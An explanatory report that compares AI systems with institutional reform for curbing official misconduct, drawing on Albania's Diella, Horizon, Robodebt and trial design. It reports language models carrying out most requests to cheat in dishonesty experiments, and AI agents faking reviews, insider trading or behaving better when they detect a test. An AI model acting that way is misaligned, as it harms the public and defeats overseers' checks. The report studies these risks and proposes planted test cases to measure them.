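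Politicians on both sides have objected. When police arrested Ilir Meta, a former president who now leads an opposition party, his party called it a "criminal kidnapping", according to DW. When a court suspended Balluku from office, Rama challenged the decision, and the Constitutional Court reinstated her until its final ruling. Even a legally independent special prosecutor can need the government to tolerate the results of its work.

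SPAK has a record of charges and convictions, and it acted against the heads of the agency that ran the AI. In its November 2025 report, which Koha quotes, the European Union said the office had "produced positive results in combating high-level corruption". This record does not show that the reform worked better than the AI, because Diella has not yet done the job that Rama announced and SPAK started several years earlier.

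More prosecutions don't prove that there is less corruption, any more than extra complaints prove that policing has got worse. Prosecutors usually act after the money has gone, whereas software that checked a contract's specification before companies bid could prevent the loss.

In his speech, Rama also gave figures on another kind of reform, changes to the rules for tenders. He said the share of procurement procedures that officials settled by direct negotiation, without public notice, fell from 31% in 2012 to 2.4% last year. In 2025, 23% of Albanian contracts had only one bidder, compared with 32.3% in the European Union. If these figures are right, Albania made real progress without AI. However, a tender counts as competitive on both measures even if the winner is fixed and the other bidders are there for show. SPAK accuses three other businessmen in the agency case of helping the scheme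 through fake invoices and sham participation in tenders.

A better measure would be the price and quality of what the state receives. Once Albania uses Diella for tenders, engineers could value a random sample of finished projects, some tendered with Diella and some without, much as Olken did with Indonesian village roads. Albania could introduce the system in randomly chosen ministries first, so that SPAK's work would affect ministries with and without it equally.

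### Cheating through a machine

Software might also lead people to behave worse than they would without it. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this with a game in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. Participants saw ten rolls of a die on a screen and reported each one. They earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by lying.

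The first experiment randomly assigned 597 Americans to four groups. One group reported the rolls themselves, and the other three had a program do it. The second group gave the program an explicit rule, such as "if the roll is 2, report 6". The third chose whether to train it on honest, partly dishonest or wholly dishonest example data. The fourth set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

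| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| By themselves | 95% |
| Through explicit rules | About 75% |
| Through example data | About 50% |
| Through a goal on a dial | About 15% |

A second experiment, with 801 people who could choose whether to delegate, gave almost the same rates. Köbis and colleagues' explanation is that a vague instruction lets people profit from a lie without putting it into words, which makes it feel less like cheating.

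The fall to 15% probably exaggerates the effect somewhat. Anyone who set the dial even one notch below full accuracy counted as a partial cheat, though some may have seen that setting as a reasonable compromise rather than a lie. The stakes were also tiny. The drop from 95% to 75% when people had to spell out every false report is harder to dismiss, and the researchers hadn't expected it.

In a public office, the way officials instruct software affects how easily they can hide favouritism. If a mayor wants a cousin's company to win a contract and the software needs explicit rules, he has to write something incriminating. If the software accepts broad goals, he can tell it to favour "reliable local partners". If it learns from examples, he can choose examples from the years in which his cousin's company won.

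Köbis and colleagues then compared software with human helpers by having 390 people write instructions in ordinary English for a person and for a language model. There was no clear evidence that they asked the model to cheat more often than the person. In a follow-up, people earned money and had to declare it for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. They asked for slightly more cheating when a machine would file the declaration. On average, they intended the machine to declare 82.9% of their income and a person to declare 85.0%.

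Human and AI helpers differed much more in how often they obeyed than in the instructions they received. Across the two games, people carried out only about 25% to 40% of the requests to cheat as much as possible, although they earned more by obeying. In the die game, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet obeyed 98% of such requests and Llama 3.3 obeyed 79%. In the tax game, the models obeyed about 60%.

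Replacing staff with AI can shift wrongdoing to managers because it removes people who could refuse to take part. Suppose a corrupt manager needs two clerks to approve a false file, and each would agree 40% of the time, independently of the other. Both will agree only 16% of the time, and a clerk who refuses may also report him. Replacing the clerks with a model that obeys 95% of the time removes most of that obstacle. The calculation assumes that clerks decide independently, which they did not seem to do in the Delhi licensing office, where everyone gained from the scheme. Replacement could therefore remove an important safeguard if the staff are honest, but little is lost if they are already corrupt.

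The researchers tried to stop the models from cheating by adding one of three warnings. The general warning was that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity, the specific one was that misreporting a roll is dishonest, and the strict one was that the model was not permitted to misreport rolls under any circumstances. They put each warning in the system operator's background instructions or at the end of the user's message. The strict warning at the end of the user's message worked best. With the other combinations of warning and placement, GPT-4 mostly stopped cheating in the die game, but the three newer models mostly kept cheating.

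A strict ban on one named act is hard to extend to a whole office, because someone has to foresee each kind of cheating and write a ban for it. The corrupt manager may also be the person who writes the warnings. All four models date from 2023 and 2024, so the rates are a poor guide to how often current models would obey. A buyer should repeat the test on the model it intends to use.

*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports an experiment with a game in which everyone may lose their money unless the group contributes enough. People cooperated more when they delegated to programs. The paper also cites a study by Alain Cohn and colleagues in which people cheated about three times as much when they dealt with a machine instead of a person. If that holds in public offices, some wrongdoing could move to the applicants, who may find it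 easier to lie to a form than to a clerk.

### When the computer accuses

In two scandals, one in Britain and one in Australia, institutions relied on software output to wrongly accuse people of taking money. Britain's Horizon was accounting software, and Australia's Robodebt mostly matched records and averaged annual income over 26 fortnights. Although neither was modern AI, the two cases are still the best evidence on what institutions do when people deny an accusation based on a machine's output.

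In 1999 the British Post Office began installing Horizon, supplied by the technology company Fujitsu, in its branches. Sub-postmasters ran many of these branches as small businesses and had to cover any missing money. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded repayment and often prosecuted. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data, mostly for theft, fraud or false accounting. The Post Office itself brought about 700 of those prosecutions. In 2010 a jury convicted Seema Misra of stealing £74,609 from her branch in Surrey, and she went to prison while pregnant.

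Bugs could make Horizon show shortfalls that didn't exist, and Fujitsu's staff could change a branch's accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster knowing. In December 2019 a High Court judge, Peter Fraser, ruled that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust". The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's, and Parliament cancelled hundreds more in 2024.

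The Horizon case began with software errors and grew into serious misconduct. In 2013 a barrister advising the Post Office warned that its expert witness from Fujitsu had not told the courts about bugs he knew of. The public inquiry, whose first report came out in July 2025, found that some senior staff knew or should have known that the original version of Horizon could make mistakes, while the Post Office kept up the fiction that the system's data were always accurate. No bribe was needed for this to happen, because admitting the fault would have put years of convictions in doubt.

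A change in the law made it easier for the Post Office to use records from its Horizon accounting system against shopkeepers. Until 2000, English prosecutors who relied on computer records had to show that the computer had been working properly. After that, courts presumed it had been unless the defence produced evidence to the contrary. A shopkeeper with no access to Horizon's records would have struggled to produce any.

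Even a very accurate system can implicate many innocent people. Suppose 20 of 20,000 branch managers steal in a given year. The software catches all of them, but it also shows a false shortfall at one in every thousand honest branches, which implicates about 20 innocent managers. The software is right about 99.9% of branches, yet half of the managers it implicates are innocent. A court told only the 99.9% figure may convict them along with the guilty.

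Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, looked for welfare overpayments. It took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight. A person might have earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job, claimed benefits and truthfully reported no income. The yearly total of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so this person would appear to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits.

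Staff had previously treated such a mismatch as a reason to investigate, and often asked employers for pay records. Under Robodebt, the person had to prove the debt wrong, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. Cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. According to the Federal Court, the government unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected A$751 million of it.

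Officials had reason to doubt that averaging was lawful. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that it did not fit the law, and members of the appeals tribunal ruled against it from 2017. The department didn't appeal those rulings, so no higher court considered the method, and it went on using averaging for everyone else. The government conceded the point in court only in November 2019. A royal commission (a public inquiry with strong legal powers) concluded in 2023 that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal".

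In both cases, each accused person saw only one file, while the organisation saw all of them and had the most to lose by admitting a pattern. A modern AI system could make this worse, since it may have no list of known bugs and can produce a fluent explanation for a wrong accusation. It could also help if somebody independent read its findings, because a model that processed every complaint might detect that hundreds of people with no criminal record were describing the same fault.

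### The person in the loop

The usual safeguard is to have an official check the software's decisions. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* examines 41 policies that call for such oversight and argues that most people can't do what these policies expect. People accept bad advice because it comes from a computer, and when they do overrule the software they often make things worse. The policies then do harm of their own, because an agency can adopt a faulty system and defend it by pointing to the official who is supposed to catch its mistakes.

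The record of bail judges and Kenyan clinical officers mostly fits Green's argument about human oversight. But concluding that oversight never works would go too far, because a few of the judges improved on the algorithm and coaching led the clinical officers to respond to more warnings. Green's proposal allows for this. Before adopting a system, an agency would have to show evidence that people can oversee it, and the public and its representatives could then review the decision. It would be fair to demand the same of a reform that relies on supervisors to catch bad officials.

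Oversight also affects who gets the blame. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) coined "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed for a failure over which they had little control. Elish compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, because the nearest human absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it. Her examples include the pilots of Air France Flight 447, who suddenly had to take over when the autopilot switched off in 2009.

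A later case shows how hard it can be to divide the blame fairly. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, Uber had turned off the car's built-in emergency braking, and the safety driver had been looking at a phone. The driver was at fault, but so were people who had made decisions about the car long before the trip. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, while the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and got three years' probation.

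Blame can also move to the machine. Tirana Times reported that when Rama introduced Diella, one Albanian wrote on Facebook that the stealing would continue "but now the blame will go to Diella". The Lowy Institute quotes a similar joke about blaming the bot. Diella may one day take the blame for a minister's wrongdoing, as sub-postmasters did for Horizon's faults, and in both cases the people who chose and ran the system would escape it.

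A serious reply, related to the claim that software is easier to repair than people, is that machines leave records. Köbis and colleagues mention that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person. A mayor can instruct a clerk without writing anything down, but he has to type something into a program. Once a court examined Robodebt's arithmetic, the same flaw was plain in hundreds of thousands of cases. In the trials of the Oakland officers accused of planting drugs, each incident depended on whom the jurors believed, and no jury convicted any of the officers.

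Horizon supports this reply too, but it shows how long the evidence can stay hidden. Fujitsu's engineers kept a log of known errors, which helped 555 sub-postmasters win in the High Court. The log had existed for years while people went to prison, and the Post Office resisted handing it over. So a record protects people only if someone outside the organisation can demand it in time to help them. It also has to contain something useful, and even a perfect record of a typed order to "maximize profit" proves very little.

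### AI systems that break the rules

AI systems themselves can also break rules without being told to. The risk is greatest with AI agents, because they can take many steps before anyone checks their work. If a permit office tells an agent to clear its backlog by Friday, the agent might mark files as reviewed without opening them. It is debatable whether software can "know" that it is breaking a duty, but if an unsafe building is approved this way, the people next door are in the same danger either way.

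Köbis and colleagues cite research in which AI agents pursuing profit engaged in insider trading (trading on confidential information) without anyone telling them to. This shows that the problem is real, but not how often an agent would break the rules in a public office.

Testers can measure how often an AI agent cheats on invented tasks, but an office can't predict cheating by multiplying that rate by its caseload. An agent that cheats in 1% of test runs won't necessarily cheat on 100 of 10,000 permit applications. The true figure could be far lower, because a test for cheating has to offer a chance to cheat, while an ordinary permit may offer no shortcut worth taking. It could also be higher if the office sets impossible deadlines, gives the agent access to more systems than it needs, or rewards finished files without checking them. A test run may also involve much more or much less work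 than a permit, and a model that recognises a test may behave better there than at work.

Unless clerks have faced the same tasks, nobody can tell whether a 1% rate of misconduct in tests is better or worse than that of the staff the agent would replace. Staff at KPMG and EY shared exam answers, so the human rate isn't zero.

An office could get its own figures by adding invented applications with known faults to the work of both its AI agents and its clerks, much as the Delhi researchers sent actors to licensing agents. It should keep doing this after the system is in use, because an update can change a model's behaviour. An outside body should supply the applications and see the results first. If the head of the office or the supplier knows which files are invented, they can set the system to follow the rules only for those files.

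## How should an agency choose between AI and reform, or combine them?

Planted applications can show an office how often its clerks or its software decide wrongly. They don't show why, and the cause largely determines which remedies are worth trying. An agency can get from a known problem to a choice in six steps:

1. Name the wrong and find its cause.
2. List the remedies that act on that cause, with and without AI.
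3. Add a simple rule to the list, such as a points score or a fixed limit.
4. Estimate the harm and cost of each option, including doing nothing.
5. Write down what result would end the scheme.
6. Test the most promising options, by lottery if possible.

An agency that starts with a vendor's product instead will tend to describe its problem as one that the product can solve.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

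A housing department's inspectors might keep passing unsafe flats because they are rushed, badly trained, inconsistent or bribed, or because their director is protecting a landlord. The department can start to tell these causes apart by sending inspectors to flats that an outside engineer has already checked.

| Cause | Likely sign | Remedies without AI | Useful job for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overload | Mistakes rise on busy days | More staff, fewer steps | Clearing simple cases |
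| Ignorance | Inspectors miss the same fault even with time to spare | Training, feedback | Advice on each case |
| Inconsistency | Two inspectors disagree about the same flat | Clearer rules, paired inspections | Applying one standard |
| Private gain | Inspectors find faults in practice tests but not in certain landlords' flats | Random assignment, surprise rechecks, prosecution | Sending warnings to an outside investigator |
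| Leaders' complicity | Complaints reach the director and nothing happens | Outside prosecutor, court or inspectorate | Analysing records that outsiders hold |

An overloaded inspector would assess most flats correctly with more time, so the remedy has to free up time, as AI did for Swedish radiologists. Shorter shifts for trainee doctors left less time for the work where hospitals hired too few people to cover the lost hours.

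An inspector who makes mistakes out of ignorance needs information, which can come from a teacher or a program as long as the inspector uses it. A course is probably enough to teach ten common faults, but software is better when there are hundreds of rare ones that nobody can remember.

Software or a simple rule is best suited to fixing inconsistency, because either would hold every flat to the same standard. The department has to get that standard right first.

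A bribed inspector already knows that the flat is unsafe, so neither a training course nor an on-screen warning will prevent a false report. The remedy has to change who gains from a false report, as Gujarat's audit reform did, or who can see the evidence. Software that makes the decision in the inspector's place could also help, as long as whoever takes the photographs gains nothing by faking them.

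If an agency's leaders are complicit in misconduct, any remedy they control will probably fail, whether it is a training course, an internal inspectorate or an AI system, because they decide how it operates and receive its warnings. Outsiders have to apply the pressure, as Albania's special prosecutors and the court that oversaw Oakland's police did.

### When does a technological fix work?

In 2008 Daniel Sarewitz, who studies science policy, and the economist Richard Nelson proposed three rules in *Nature* for judging whether technology is likely to solve a social problem. ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* summarises them:

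- The technology should itself contain most of the cause and effect that links the problem to the solution.
- People should be able to judge its effects by fairly clear and uncontroversial criteria.
- Research should improve a standard technical core that already exists.

Vaccination meets all three. Its effect comes mostly from the vaccine itself, so it succeeds even where the health system is poor. Teaching children to read is different because the result depends on training and practice in each classroom. Sarewitz and Nelson see no convincing evidence that teaching methods have become more effective, even over a century.

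AI that reads mammograms is fairly close to the vaccine. It is meant to catch tumours that radiologists overlook but that are visible in the image. Doctors can check its findings with biopsies and count the cancers that appear later, though they disagree about how many of the extra tumours it finds needed treatment. The software also builds on a standard scan and an established way of reading that scan.

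A bail risk score is closer to reading lessons, because it does nothing by itself to get a defendant to court. A judge has to act on the score, and the judge's decision then has to change what the defendant does. The Dane County researchers thought this change happened for only about 5% of people arrested. People also disagree about what counts as success, because they weigh jail, crime and racial fairness differently. Courts have a standard core to improve, the points system, but improving it would solve neither problem.

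*A formal discussion of the Sarewitz-Nelson rules*, by Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz, points out that meeting the rules doesn't guarantee success and that some technologies succeed without meeting them. Alessandro Volta, for example, invented the electric battery with little theory and no standard core to build on. The paper recommends using the rules to eliminate poor options, which seems right for an agency drawing up a list of options. Sarewitz and Nelson were also writing about where to spend research money, so an agency buying a finished product should instead ask whether the product already works in similar offices.

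### The case against predicting people

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, argue that one whole class of AI system should count as illegitimate until its developer justifies it. These systems use machine learning to predict a person's future, and officials or companies then use the prediction to decide how to treat that person. Bail scores and child-protection scores are examples. Wang and colleagues raise seven objections:

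- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A student may be likely to drop out because she is moving to another city, and extra tutoring won't stop her.
- The outcome in the records may differ from the one that matters, as arrests differ from crimes.
- The people in the training data may differ from those the system judges. In some places that use the Public Safety Assessment, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in the data behind it, so its cut-offs lead courts to jail too many people.
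- Social outcomes are hard to predict. The COMPAS risk score had access to 137 facts about each defendant, but a simple formula using two did almost as well.
- When an outcome is more common in one group than another, errors will fall unequally, and adjusting the program does nothing about the reasons for the difference.
- Giving people a real chance to challenge a decision takes staff time, which eats into the promised savings.
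- People adapt to the score. Under a rejected American plan for allocating kidneys, patients whose kidneys failed younger would have been more likely to get a transplant, which gave them less reason to protect their kidneys.

"Against Predictive Optimization" checks eight systems for seven flaws and reports at least some evidence of every flaw in every system. More than half of that evidence is partial or circumstantial, which the paper attributes to companies' secrecy and a lack of research. The case against COMPAS and a Pennsylvania child-protection score is much firmer than the case against the other six systems.

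Wang and colleagues' argument also covers only part of what this debate calls AI. The driving test in Dehradun and the software that reads mammograms assess something that has already happened or exists, so most of these objections apply to them less directly. Wang and colleagues also accept that the stakes matter, and that imposing a burden needs more justification than offering an opportunity. By that standard, using predictions to fill places on a police training course is much easier to defend than using them to jail people.

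Officials learn how to satisfy an inspector, just as applicants learn how to raise the score an AI gives them, so anyone who proposes either AI or reform should have to show that it works.

For an agency, their most useful point is that prediction can narrow the range of remedies it considers. A court focused on predicting who will miss a hearing may never consider how to help more people attend. Alissa Fishbane, Aurélie Ouss and Anuj Shah (2020) tested two ways to improve attendance for minor offences in New York. Text-message reminders cut missed court dates by 21%, and a clearer summons form cut them by 13%. The effect may differ for serious charges, but both measures are cheap enough that any court should consider them.

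Wang and colleagues offer four alternatives. An agency can repair the flaws one at a time, for instance by replacing a complicated model with a simple one. It can change the institution so that fewer people compete for the same scarce help. It can return to fixed categories, or it can hold a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard. They accept that a lottery may be wrong for bail, but it could suit research grants or college places, and it would give researchers a fair comparison group at no extra cost.

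### A trial with four groups

Suppose the housing department has narrowed its list to one reform and one AI system. Under the reform, inspectors swap districts and an outside engineer rechecks some of the flats they inspect without warning. The AI system passes or fails each flat from photographs. The department assigns 80 district offices by lottery to four equal groups, and the engineer measures the results in every group. These invented figures are per 1,000 inspections and assume that each wrong decision does $1,000 of harm.

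| Group | Wrong decisions | Harm | Cost of remedy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 200 | $200,000 | $0 | $200,000 |
| Reform only | 140 | $140,000 | $35,000 | $175,000 |
| AI only | 120 | $120,000 | $45,000 | $165,000 |
| Both | 90 | $90,000 | $80,000 | $170,000 |

The reform alone prevents 60 wrong decisions, and AI alone prevents 80. If the effects simply added up, offices with both would make 200 − 60 − 80 = 60 wrong decisions. They made 90, so the remedies undercut each other by 30. Statisticians call this figure the interaction:

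interaction = both − reform only − AI only + neither

90 − 140 − 120 + 200 = 30

The table counts wrong decisions, so a positive interaction means the remedies make each other less effective, and a negative one means they make each other more effective. If offices with both remedies had made only 40 wrong decisions, the interaction would have been −20.

Some undercutting is normal, since both remedies will catch some of the same missing smoke alarms. Used alone, the reform cuts wrong decisions by 30% and AI cuts them by 40%. If AI also removed 40% of the 140 that remain after the reform, 84 would be left, close to the 90 in the table. In percentage terms, the two remedies barely reduce each other's effect. The number of wrong decisions prevented is still the better guide to spending, because the department is paying to reduce the number of unsafe flats and wrongful refusals.

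AI and reform reinforce each other when one protects the other from cheating. For example, a bribed inspector could send the software photographs of a different flat, but the engineer's surprise visits might deter him.

Adding the reform to the AI prevents another $30,000 of harm but costs $35,000, so AI alone has the lowest total. A department that tested each remedy separately and added the effects would have expected the combination to total $140,000, and would have bought both.

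A two-group trial can't reveal the interaction, whichever two groups it compares:

- Offices with both remedies make 110 fewer wrong decisions than offices with neither, but that comparison doesn't show which remedy was responsible.
- AI prevents 80 wrong decisions in ordinary offices, but only 50 in offices that have already reformed.
- AI beats the reform by 20, which gives no information about using them together.

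Olken's trial in Indonesian villages varied audits and villagers' participation separately, so Gonzalez and colleagues could later check whether one weakened the other.

The main drawback is the number of offices needed to measure the interaction, meaning how much one remedy's effect changes when the other is present. With equal groups, the margin of error for the interaction is twice as large as for either remedy's average effect, so measuring it as precisely takes four times as many offices. A trial with 80 offices might show clearly that AI works and still leave the interaction uncertain. Assigning individual inspectors instead of whole offices would give a larger sample, but inspectors in the same office learn from one another, which would blur the differences between the groups.

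### Deciding when to stop

Agencies often decide before they have the evidence, as Dane County did when it adopted its risk score for every eligible case and Aurora did when it dropped its AI monitoring. Publishing a stopping rule before the trial would make such early decisions harder to defend.

The housing department could base its rule on the costs. AI costs $45,000 per 1,000 inspections, so it beats doing nothing if it leaves fewer than 155 wrong decisions, and it beats the reform's total of $175,000 if it leaves fewer than 130. If the rule sets only the limit of 155, the department could keep software that is worse than the reform it rejected. Since nobody knows the reform's results beforehand, the rule should require the department to compare the totals when the trial ends.

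The rule should also set a date for measuring the results and name the person who will do it, preferably the outside engineer and not the vendor. If the difference could easily be due to chance, the department might extend the trial or choose the option that is easier to reverse. A serious danger, such as software that keeps passing flats with gas leaks, should end the trial early. The reform needs the same deadline, or the department may scrap a disappointing AI system and keep an equally disappointing training course for years.

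### When one remedy delays the other

Spending money and attention on AI may delay a reform that would have done more good, a problem called crowding out. Wang and colleagues argue that the appeal of prediction leaves other remedies unexplored. Jasanoff (2021), in *The Dangerous Appeal of Tech*, contrasts American subsidies for vaccine makers with what she describes as decades of underinvestment in elder care and nursing homes. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Jasanoff measure how the money would otherwise have been used. The vaccine example can also support spending on technology, since Covid vaccines saved many lives in nursing homes.

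Research on climate policy offers some indirect evidence on whether an easier remedy reduces political pressure for a harder one. David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein (2019) found that people were less likely to support a carbon tax when they could also choose a milder policy of enrolling households in green electricity by default. The researchers suggest that the easy option gave people false hope of avoiding the costly one. Christine Merk and colleagues (2016) found no such effect in Germany. People told about a proposal to cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere did more to offset their own emissions than people who hadn't heard about it. An easier remedy can therefore crowd out a harder one but doesn't always do so, and neither study involved AI or official misconduct.

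A reform can delay useful AI in the same way. A police chief who has sent every officer on an implicit-bias course can tell the city council that the department has dealt with discrimination. The council may then see no need for software that helps auditors find undocumented stops.

Before buying an AI system, an agency could publish the budget and start date of the reform it would otherwise have pursued, then report each year on what happened to both. It could also run a trial in which some offices get AI, some get reform, some get both and some get neither. If offices with AI alone cut their ordinary supervision more than offices with neither remedy, the AI is probably displacing that supervision. The trial would not reveal a cut that the head office made everywhere.

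### What governments require

British, American, European and Canadian rules all tell public agencies to assess their AI systems, but none requires a test against the best reform.

The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2025) comes closest to asking for a proper trial, advising evaluators to consider a randomised design first. They can vary by lottery who gets the AI, when they get it, or who is encouraged to use it. The College of Policing's *Impact evaluation* likewise calls a randomised trial the most robust way to measure the effect of police AI. The government also wants evaluators to record exactly what "business as usual" was before the AI arrived. That is good advice, but an agency could follow all of it and still compare its AI only with a badly run office. The government acknowledged in the guidance that few such evaluations had taken place.

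In the United States, the White House Office of Management and Budget briefly went further. Its *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) required agencies to show that AI affecting people's rights or safety suited the task better than "alternative strategies", but only if they couldn't quantify the AI's benefits.

OMB replaced those rules in April 2025. Agencies now assess the expected benefit of "high-impact" AI against "existing agency processes", and the rules no longer mention alternative strategies. Agencies must stop using high-impact AI that doesn't comply with the required safeguards, unless their chief AI officer grants a waiver. Small, short pilots are exempt, which makes trials easier to run. But an agency can comply by testing, documenting and monitoring its system, even if a cheap reform would have worked better.

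The European Union's AI Act treats many uses of AI in policing, courts and public benefits as high-risk. Article 27 requires public bodies to assess how most such systems will affect fundamental rights before first using them. They must describe who could be harmed, how people will oversee the system and what they will do if something goes wrong. They don't have to compare the system with an alternative that doesn't use AI. EU data-protection law comes a little closer to requiring that comparison, because an agency planning a risky use of personal data must assess whether that use is necessary and proportionate. Most of the AI Act's high-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for uses such as policing, courts and public benefits, so an agency should check which date applies.

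Canada asks most directly about alternatives to automation. When federal departments design an automated decision system, they must complete a questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. They update it before the system goes into use and publish the result. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) includes a question on whether the department considered non-automated processes and, if so, why it preferred automation. Departments must also describe their current performance and the consequences of not using the system.

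A department that answers "no" to the question about alternatives is asked nothing further, and one that answers "yes" has to give a reason but not a test result. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, systems with at least a moderate impact also need a peer review, so a reviewer could press for a better answer. Canada could fix most of this problem by requiring departments to name their best non-automated option and publish its expected errors and cost beside those of the AI.
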